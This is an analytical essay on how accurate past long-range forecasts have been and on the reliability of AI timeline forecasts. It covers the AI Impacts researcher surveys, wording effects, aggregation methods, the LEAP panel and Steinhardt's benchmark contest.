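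The most notorious AI prediction may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser lists good reasons to doubt the journalist: the article misspelled the name of the robot it was about, credited it with abilities it didn't have, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". But nobody disputes that Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

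People rarely repeat the cautious statements from the same years. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another Dartmouth organiser, did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve networks for a decade or two. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had bet against Levy, thought human-level AI might take from five to 500 years. Most early papers on AI gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

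AI Impacts tried to estimate the size of these effects. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and AI Impacts guesses that this makes researchers' median dates around two decades earlier than other people's. Short-term predictions are also more likely to be published, which might add somewhat less than a decade to the gap. Both numbers are rough. If they are anywhere near correct, a reader of published predictions in 1960 would have expected AI sooner than researchers of the time did on average.

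The collected predictions come mostly from a narrow circle of people. Muehlhauser examined 65 predictions in an edited version of Armstrong and Sotala's data. Forty-six came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three were made between 1971 and 1992, although companies spent heavily on AI during the 1980s. Excitement in that decade was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field, and few people predicted dates for anything more general.

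A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers thought when the famous predictions were still recent. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Twenty-seven percent answered within twenty years, and 42% answered more than fifty years. The larger group is rarely quoted, but it was right that computers would not reach this level before 2022.

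## Forecasts of twenty years and more in other fields

A forecast made in 2026 for 2050 covers 24 years, and too few AI forecasts of that length have reached their target dates to show how accurate they usually are. Researchers in other fields have graded larger collections of long-range forecasts, on subjects from nuclear weapons to household inventions. The share graded as correct ranges from 14% to about 80% across their studies. Some of that variation reflects how predictable the subjects were, but a good deal of it comes from the grading rules.

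### Nuclear weapons and national borders

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters for probabilities about world politics over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to openly become a nuclear power. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation. People who had studied a topic professionally counted as experts on it, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

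Tetlock and colleagues compared both groups with two simple baselines. The first always predicts no change. The second gives every candidate the same probability, equal to the share that actually changed. The second baseline is hard to beat because nobody could have known that share in advance. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Topic | Years ahead | "No change" | Same probability for all | Generalists | Experts |
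|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was half that of the better baseline. On average, they had given a probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not. The border experts also beat the baselines, though only narrowly at 25 years, and did no better than the generalists. They had given an average probability of 37% to the border changes that happened.

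A likely reason for the difference is that building a bomb takes years of visible engineering work, and specialists know which steps to look for. Political scientists have no comparable list of steps that lead to a secession.

The nuclear result rests on only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they concede that the period was placid.

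They also asked in 1997 whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts gave this an average chance of 11% within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave it 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better, but a single nuclear strike would have reversed the ranking. Similarly, people who doubt that AI will advance abruptly will look like the better forecasters for as long as it doesn't.

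Many of the forecasters also raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than this formula implies. Somebody who thinks hard about the probability for AI in 2031 and then adds a little to it for 2050 could easily make the same mistake.

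### Inventions and weapons

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed a hundred innovations as "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". It drew on five years of the institute's work. According to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, Kahn's biographer considered the book the most important single work of futurology.

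In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the list's hundred items "good and timely". Albright then sorted the items into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

The economist John Kay noticed the same pattern in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). Nobody was mining the oceans or living in undersea colonies, he wrote. Automated grocery stores were technically feasible, but people didn't want them. The grocery forecast was right about ability and wrong about use, so its grade depends on which of the two is being judged.

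Albright attributes the success with computers to their steady improvement and falling prices, a trend that was already under way by 1967 and continued. But Kay points out that anyone in 1966 who extended the trends in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. It is much easier to see in hindsight that computing was the field whose trend would continue.

Military forecasts show a similar gap between electronics and heavy machinery. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses 81 statements, nearly all about 2020, from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any country had tested it successfully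 as a complete system, sold it or put it into use, even experimentally. Like a capability deadline, the grades therefore measure ability rather than adoption.

The average grade was 0.76. It was 0.87 for the 38 statements about sensors, networks and electronic warfare, and 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. Statements about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons aimed at targets in plain view scored lowest, at 0.50.

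Some of the statements were easy, such as "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield". Without a baseline, nobody can tell how much of the 0.76 score took foresight. The study also leaves out technologies that the forecasters failed to foresee, which Kott and Perconti consider a serious gap. Both men held senior posts at the Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending. But they dropped the forecasts' original caveats and graded the list two years before the deadline, and both choices probably lowered the score.

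Knowing that forecasts were accurate on average would not have helped a reader in 2000 decide which source to believe. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another expected no such guns on land or in the air.

### The effect of the method, the horizon and the grading rule

The largest of these reviews, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), covers population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Its forecasts looked ahead ten years or more and came from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, including Gordon and Helmer's RAND study and Kahn and Wiener's book. Of the 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, researchers were able to check 435 and analysed 423 of those.

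A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within a margin on either side of the predicted date equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. By that rule, a 2026 forecast for 2050 would be right if the event came between about 2043 and 2057.

Forecasts based on trends, whether numerical or descriptive, were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Economic forecasts were the least accurate. Events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. Forecasts of more than twenty years did no worse than ten-year forecasts.

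The earlier *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) found the opposite using the same 30% rule. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. The study left out forecasts of more than twenty years because there were so few, so we can infer little about forecasts for 2050 from the 14% figure.

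The rule allows larger errors in longer forecasts, so an error of six years counts as a miss for a ten-year forecast but not for a 24-year one. The result Mullins reports is therefore compatible with errors that grow in proportion to the horizon, and it offers little reassurance to a reader who needs to know the decade in which something will happen.

The 30% rule also explains part of the gap between 14% and Kott and Perconti's 76%. Suppose somebody in 1995 predicted a new sensor for 2020 and it arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct because the sensor existed by the deadline. Under the 30% rule it would fail, because the sensor came 15 years early and the rule allows only seven and a half. A forecast for "by 2050" is easier to get right than one for "in 2050", and many AI forecasts could be read either way.

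Fye and colleagues found that numerical methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, while events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen at some point. An AI researcher's confidence that a machine will eventually do some task may therefore deserve more trust than the year the researcher gives.

Older predictions give less reason to defer to experts. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all. Predictions that things would stay as they were proved about as accurate as predictions of change, so an incapability claim doesn't deserve extra trust merely for being cautious. Predictions about the effects of a technology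 were less accurate than those about the technology itself, which is a reason to trust forecasts of AI's abilities more than forecasts of their effects on jobs.

### Forecasts that nobody can grade

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study for Open Philanthropy and was disappointed by how little he could learn from it. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he argues that most past forecasting exercises have the same defects.

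Vagueness is the most obvious problem. One forecast from 1964 was for "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. Another was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even a precise forecast can be awkward to check. The researchers grading a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 had two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

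Forecasters also seldom said how sure they were. Suppose half of a forecaster's predictions come true. If each was given a 50% chance, the average Brier score is 0.25 and the calibration is perfect. If each was given a 90% chance, the score is 0.41 and anyone who relied on the forecasts was badly misled. Most old reports don't let readers distinguish between these two cases.

A high success rate may just mean that the questions were easy. One forecast in the Mullins collection was that most of the world's people would still be Asian in 2000. Mullins reports that every method beat uninformed guessing, but Muehlhauser doubts that the study's model of an uninformed guess is a fair comparison. He also complains that people usually argue about long-range forecasting with hand-picked examples, with optimists listing predictions that look prescient in hindsight and pessimists listing embarrassing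 ones.

These objections are strong against any single success rate, including the 76%, but weaker against comparisons within one study, where the same graders applied the same rules to electronics and to vehicles. Tetlock and colleagues' study, which appeared after Muehlhauser's essay, also avoids the worst of the objections, because its forecasters gave probabilities on fixed questions and the study compared their forecasts with baselines. Its main weakness is its small samples, which Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge.

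Muehlhauser also complains that forecasters rarely expected anyone to check their forecasts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has tried to fix this for AI. In January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050, and in Brooks (2019), *Predictions Scorecard*, he promised to grade them every year. He grades them himself, but readers can compare his grades with the original wording.

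### Three novelists and a harsher grader

In 1964 the novelist Isaac Asimov predicted what life would be like in 2014, and when that year came, newspapers praised his accuracy. Kott and Perconti note that the praise was anecdotal and that they knew of no numerical grading of his predictions.

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, later arranged one. He wanted people who had thought seriously about technology but had not become famous for correct predictions, so he chose three science-fiction writers, Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a consultancy, collected and scored their non-fiction predictions. Of the predictions it could clearly mark right or wrong, Asimov and Clarke each got roughly 45% right and Heinlein about a quarter. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky called the record respectable because the writers were predicting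 new technologies decades ahead and had put in far less work than a modern research team would.

The programmer Dan Luu disagreed. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022), he graded a different set of well-known futurists and put most of them at about 10% or lower. One was Ray Kurzweil, whom Armstrong and colleagues' volunteers had given 42% for one book. Luu also thought the scoring of the three novelists was too lenient. The forecasters he found with better records were mostly people predicting developments in fields they knew in detail.

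Neither percentage is evidence of foresight unless the predictions were hard to get right, and the same is true of Kurzweil's 42%. Luu's stricter standard is more useful for planning, because a planner needs the stated thing to happen by the stated date. But Karnofsky reasonably argues that a few successes among bold predictions can be valuable to someone who treats the predictions as possibilities. Neither grading supports taking a futurist's flat assertion at face value, since the novelists were wrong more often than right even on the generous scoring.

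### How far this carries over to AI

AI changes faster than borders and nuclear arsenals, whose slow change made them manageable to forecast. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions on which fewer than a quarter of the candidates would change in 25 years, so a forecaster could do well by answering "probably not" nearly every time. The same approach would have done badly on AI tests, which often go from hard to useless within two years. The low Brier scores in the table are therefore no guide to the scores AI forecasters should expect.

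AI looks more like computing, the field that Kahn and Wiener forecast best, in that researchers measure its trends. They track the computation that goes into AI models, the price of that computation and the models' test results. Such trends can give a useful date even when nobody knows exactly what level a task requires. If a quantity doubles every year, misjudging the required level by a factor of a thousand moves the date by only ten years, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

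However, this works only if the trend continues and if the task depends on the quantity measured. A forecast for 2050 has to cover 24 years, and most tests of AI ability have existed for less time than that. Errors about the pace also compound. If two quantities start equal, and one doubles every six months while the other doubles every year, the first will be about 17 million times larger after 24 years.

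Physical limits are less useful for forecasting AI than they are in other fields. Demographers know that everyone who will be over 25 in 2050 is already alive, and nuclear specialists know that a country without fissile material can't test a bomb next year. AI developers need chips and electricity, and the years it takes to supply them limit progress somewhat in the near term. But there is time to build many more factories and power stations by 2050. Better algorithms can also achieve more with the same chips, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to match a plumber's judgement.

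Unlike bombs or borders, AI may also speed up its own development. This needn't make a forecast unreliable, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and computers have improved at a fairly steady rate. But the engineers were still doing much of the work themselves. If AI replaced them altogether, there would be no close historical parallel.

The older record therefore supports some kinds of AI forecast much more than others. A forecast that AI will reach a set level on a measured, purely digital task resembles the forecasts about computers and sensors, which did well over twenty to thirty years. A forecast about robots deserves less trust, because forecasts about vehicles and weapons did worse even when the same army scientists graded them. The full automation of labour combines digital work, physical work and a cost limit across every occupation. None of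 these studies found that a forecast this broad did well. The nearest comparison may be Kahn and Wiener's whole list, more than half of which did not arrive on time.

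## Surveys of AI researchers and what the wording does to the answer

Many of the best-known forecast dates for broad goals, such as the full automation of labour, come from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four such surveys since 2016. It gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, so the results show both what researchers expect and how much the wording affects their answers. In 2023, the date for a 50% chance of full automation was 69 years later when the question asked about occupations instead of tasks.

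### Who answers, and what they have said since 2016

AI Impacts writes to every researcher it can reach who published in the previous year at selected academic venues. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) | 50% chance of FAOL (all occupations) |
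|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Each date is the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reaches 50%. The dates up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and the 2024 figures from Portfolio. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed the people it had invited by mistake. It published the results in September 2026, but the researchers gave the 2042 date before they had seen any AI model from 2025 or 2026.

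The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The largest drop came in the survey after ChatGPT's launch, and it was too large to be sampling noise. The drop also doesn't depend on how AI Impacts combines the answers. When researchers were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 100 years in 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and 70 years in 2023.

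These changes between surveys are easier to trust than the dates themselves. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical, so if a wording makes people answer ten years too late every time, subtracting one survey's date from another's removes the error. The respondents change between surveys, but in 2023 researchers from the newly added venues gave much the same answers as those from NeurIPS and ICML.

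Most of the people AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't reply, and their views may differ from those of the people who do. In a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the response rate is normal. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but the expected rate is about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another large survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate.

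But a normal response rate doesn't make a sample representative. The nine in ten people who don't answer could in principle hold any opinion, so the case for the sample has to rest on indirect evidence, some of which is good. AI Impacts pays respondents, typically $50, and the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them.

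AI Impacts also looked up details of many people who had not replied to the 2023 survey. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely as average to take part, and those who took part expected HLMI sooner than others did. If everyone had replied, the forecast date might therefore have been slightly earlier. Such checks can't detect differences of opinion between people with the same background who reply and those who don't. The most persuasive check in the *FAQ* found that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else, but that answer was about the risk of human extinction, not dates.

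### Tasks and occupations

Each researcher is assigned at random to the question about every task (HLMI) or the one about every occupation (FAOL). Two large groups chosen at random should hold nearly the same opinions, so if their answers differ greatly, the difference must come from the questions.

In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered a question about tasks and 774 answered one about occupations. The 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In 2024, the dates were 2042 and 2098, which narrowed the gap from 69 years to 56.

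The order of the dates is also hard to justify. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or one very complicated task. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation, so HLMI should arrive no earlier than FAOL. Grace and her co-authors write that they do not know what accounts for the gap. Several explanations are plausible, but nobody has established any of them.

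Researchers may have pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation". "Task" can suggest something short and well specified, such as translating a page, while "occupation" can bring to mind a surgeon who has to deal with complications, nervous patients and a hospital's rules. If so, researchers who expect HLMI in 2047 have in mind something much easier than the definition requires.

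The earlier questions may also have influenced the answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, the researchers had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and predict when that would happen. People who have just thought about the jobs hardest to automate will probably give a later date for the whole economy. The researchers who were asked about HLMI did not answer these questions first.

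The HLMI question, unlike the FAOL question, also tells researchers to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This doesn't explain the gap between the forecasts well, although somebody who fears a war or a ban on AI research could reasonably give FAOL a later date. In the combined forecasts that AI Impacts recalculated from the 2023 data, HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, the same year in which FAOL reaches 50%. Disruption could account for that difference if researchers saw a 37.5% chance, already a gloomy estimate, that something would stop progress for good (80% × 62.5% = 50%). But FAOL would then reach 20% when HLMI reaches 32% (20% ÷ 62.5%), which is some time between 2031 and 2047. FAOL actually reaches 20% in 2051, so disruption on this scale is not enough to explain the early part of the forecast.

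Researchers may also have predicted when AI will be used to do the work, rather than when it will be able to. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but "full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which people have lost their jobs. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests a less flattering explanation, that respondents chose not to think too hard about the subject. He asks whether they really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for generations, including generations in which AI does the AI research.

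The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two versions differ in their definitions, instructions and earlier questions. It shows only that these differences together moved the answer by decades. AI Impacts could test them separately by giving some researchers the occupations question without the four occupations before it, and others the same question with the assumption about disruption added.

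Another weakness of the FAOL dates is that many respondents never gave a date or probability near them. Half of the researchers estimated the chance of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their median answer for 50 years was only 10%. For a respondent who gave that answer, the year in which the chance reaches 50% comes from a curve that AI Impacts draws through the three estimates and extends into the next century. The curve must eventually reach 100%, so it can't represent the view that full automation will never be possible. This may be one reason the FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023.

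### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

A second experiment in the same surveys is cleaner because the event stays the same. AI Impacts gives half of the researchers a set of probabilities and asks for the years, as in "In how many years will there be a 50% chance of HLMI?" It gives the other half a set of years and asks for the probabilities, as in "How likely is HLMI within 20 years?" A researcher with a settled view should give answers that fit together whichever version arrives. These were the median answers in 2023:

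| Event | Probability given, researcher names the wait | Wait given, researcher names the probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years; 50% in 20 years; 90% in 50 years | 10% within 10 years; 30% within 20 years; 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years; 50% in 70 years; 90% in 100 years | 0% within 10 years; 2% within 20 years; 10% within 50 years |

Researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years gave median answers of 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The time to a 10% chance also doubled, from 5 years to 10. AI Impacts' combined forecasts show almost the same ratio, with a 50% chance after 17 years under the first wording and 34 under the second.

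Reversing the question changed the forecast by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared and researchers revised their views of AI. The wording also affected forecasts for a nearer and more concrete goal, the automation of retail sales. Researchers' forecasts were again later when they gave the probability for a fixed year than when they gave the year for a fixed probability.

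For FAOL, the two versions can be compared directly only at a 10% chance, where the wait was 40 years in one and 50 in the other, a much smaller proportional difference than for HLMI. But the gap between tasks and occupations is large in both versions. The wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations, and the chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

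Nobody has established why researchers give earlier dates when they are asked to name years. When the question supplies the years instead, respondents may treat them as a hint about the range the survey's designers consider sensible. Or, when they have to name a year for a 10% chance, they may start with a date only a few years away and then not move far enough from it for 50%. Both explanations depend on many researchers working out a forecast on the spot instead of reporting one they already hold.

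AI Impacts also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it, without mentioning a year or a probability of human-level AI. If an area had covered a third of the distance in ten years, it would need another twenty at the same speed. The median estimate calculated this way was 19 years, much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for FAOL.

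This is weak support for the earlier date. HLMI requires human-level performance in every area, including the slowest, so it should take longer than reaching that level in a typical area. But the calculation also assumes that progress is constant, and 60% of respondents said it had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. These errors work in opposite directions, and the survey doesn't show which is larger.

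### How thousands of answers become one forecast

Each researcher gives three probabilities, each paired with a year, and AI Impacts combines these answers into a single curve that covers every year. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 survey for AI Impacts, examined the choices involved in constructing that curve. Some hardly affect the result, but others change it by decades.

AI Impacts first fitted a separate curve to each researcher's three answers. It used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, so a curve can pass exactly through two of the answers but usually not all three. When the fit was poor, the curve tended to match two answers and miss the third. One researcher, for example, gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%.

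This happened because AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest squared error in the probabilities. By that measure, a difference between 90% and 99.98% is no worse than one between 50% and 60%. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. He replaced the gamma curves with his own proprietary curves, which pass through all three points. This represents individual researchers' answers more accurately, but it barely changed the combined forecast, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

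#### Mean or median

How the individual curves are combined matters much more. AI Impacts takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median, and the two can differ widely. Researchers' mean probability for FAOL within 20 years was 12.3%, but the median was 2%, because a minority gave much higher probabilities than the rest.

One large group of researchers puts the probability of full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2080 or 2100 close to 0%, and another puts it close to 100%. Neither the mean nor the median summarises such a split well. Suppose 51 of 100 people say 5% and 49 say 95%. The mean is 49%, which nobody believes, and the median is 5%. If two people then change their answer from 5% to 95%, the mean rises only to 51%, but the median jumps to 95%.

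One could instead average the years people give for a particular probability, but a few enormous answers distort the mean. The mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. For FAOL the mean was about 784,000 years. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 that had the same problem. The median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, as the paper defined it, was 2040, and the mean was 2081.

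Adamczewski chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years, but he has very little confidence that it is better than AI Impacts' mean.

#### Why the geometric mean of odds fails

Some specialists in combining forecasts recommend a different average, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 10% means odds of 1/9. To combine *n* forecasts, one multiplies their odds, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability.

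The geometric mean of odds gives extreme forecasts more weight than the ordinary mean does. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. The larger drop is sensible if the person who says 0.1% has good reason to be ten times as doubtful as someone who says 1%.

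The method fails on the AI Impacts data because many researchers answer exactly 0% or 100%. It multiplies the odds together, so a single answer of 0%, which has odds of zero, makes the combined probability zero, whatever thousands of others think. A single answer of 100% has infinite odds and makes the combined probability 100%. If both answers occur for the same year, the result is undefined.

One remedy is to replace extreme answers with milder ones, but the result then depends on the replacement. If nine people say 50% and one says 0%, changing the zero to 1% gives a combined forecast of 39%, while 0.1% gives 33% and one in a million gives 20%. Adamczewski therefore rejects this method for a headline result, but he also uses it to show how much information AI Impacts' ordinary mean discards. For HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary mean roughly equals the geometric mean of odds after every answer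 below 10% is raised to 10% and every answer above 90% is lowered to 90%. Yet AI Impacts had asked half of the researchers specifically about 10% and 90%.

#### How far the researchers disagree

The published graphs can make researchers look more united than they are. AI Impacts drew a narrow band around its combined curve and labelled the band a 95% confidence interval. This band shows how precisely the survey measures the average opinion, and it narrows as more people reply, even if they disagree as much as before. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

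Adamczewski instead shows the range of answers from the middle half of the researchers. They put the probability of automation between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103.

This range combines equal shares of answers about tasks and answers about occupations, so some of the disagreement comes from the wording. A researcher who gave a 1% chance when asked about all occupations and one who gave 60% when asked about all tasks might have given similar answers to the same question. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. But researchers also disagreed widely when asked the same version of the question. Among those who gave a probability for HLMI within 20 years, 15% answered 4% or less and another 15% answered 75% or more.

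He combined tasks and occupations because readers tend to remember one number, and they usually get the earlier one. He looked at twenty academic works that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. With both questions combined and his other changes, the median forecast reaches 50% in 2073. This prevents writers from choosing between 2047 and 2116 to suit their argument, but 2073 depends on giving the two questions equal weight, which nothing in the data requires, and it doesn't answer either question.

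Survey data alone can't show which of these methods is the most accurate, because that requires comparing predictions with outcomes, and only some of the survey's shorter-range predictions can be checked so far. The surveys do show that AI researchers have no consensus on whether human-level AI is near or remote. In the *FAQ*, Grace lists the inconsistency and unreliability of the predictions among the survey's main weaknesses. She adds that the individual forecasts are so far apart that most must be fairly inaccurate, although the group's combined forecast could still be good.

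### A panel that votes on its own forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of a standing panel of experts, with members of the public for comparison. Using a standing panel instead of a new sample each time makes it easier to tell whether people have changed their minds or different people have answered. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the panel's forecasts. For example, the median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

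Unlike HLMI and FAOL, the panel's version of AGI covers only work that is mainly non-physical, and the panel's future members will decide by majority whether AGI exists.

This avoids some of the problems of a fixed test, but panellists have to predict their colleagues' judgement as well as the technology. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks most colleagues will take five years to agree that it has arrived, should answer 2045. Such delays are plausible, since in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 more than a fifth of the researchers thought AGI already existed but most did not.

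The panel's chance of roughly 40% for AGI by 2050 is the product of two medians, 80% for arrival before 2100 and 50% for arrival by 2050 in that case. Such a product can differ from the panel's real median, though the two sometimes match. For example, if three panellists give AGI before 2100 a chance of 60%, 80% and 90%, and their chances that it would then come by 2050 are 20%, 50% and 90%, in the same order, their overall chances for 2050 are 12%, 40% and 81%. The median of these is 40%, the same as the product of the two medians.

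If the first two panellists exchange their answers about 2050, the medians of the two separate questions are still 80% and 50%, but the overall chances become 30%, 16% and 81%, with a median of 30%. If the three instead answer 90%, 20% and 50% about 2050, the median overall chance is 45%. Multiplying the medians gives the exact result when the people who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That seems likely as a tendency, so 40% is a reasonable estimate, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

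#### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

The institute also described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including "rapid" progress, and asked panellists to forecast what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this one matched reality most closely. The average answer was 23%. The institute at first misleadingly presented this figure as an ordinary probability. It corrected both its report and its announcement after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. The blogger titotal seems to have played an important part in that criticism.

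The two readings can differ greatly. A panellist who is certain that progress will be slower than in the rapid scenario might still expect 23% of colleagues to choose it, and so answer 23% while seeing no chance of a majority choosing it. Another might see a 40% chance that 55% of the panel will choose it and a 60% chance that hardly anyone will, which also gives an expected share of about 23%. With an answer of 23%, the chance that at least half of the panel chooses the scenario could be anything from zero to 46%, because a higher chance would by itself push the expected share above 23%.

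The AGI question doesn't have this problem, because respondents give the probability that a majority will agree, and that has a yes-or-no outcome. But a vote for the rapid scenario means less than a vote that AGI exists, because panellists choose the scenario that comes closest. Even if all of them chose the rapid one in 2030, some of the achievements it describes might not have happened.

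## Forecasts of AI progress that have been scored

Nobody can score the surveyed researchers' dates for human-level AI yet, but many people have also forecast test scores, contest results and company revenues that are now known. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* pointed out in 2017 that its respondents expected many narrow milestones within ten years, which would show how reliable the experts were. For the same reason, Sarma and colleagues want regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. So far, forecasters have badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, come close on several other tests and expected some achievements too soon, so readers can't apply a single correction to every forecast.

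### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares the forecasts for 2022 with the results.

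| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exams, from school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise what is happening in a video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
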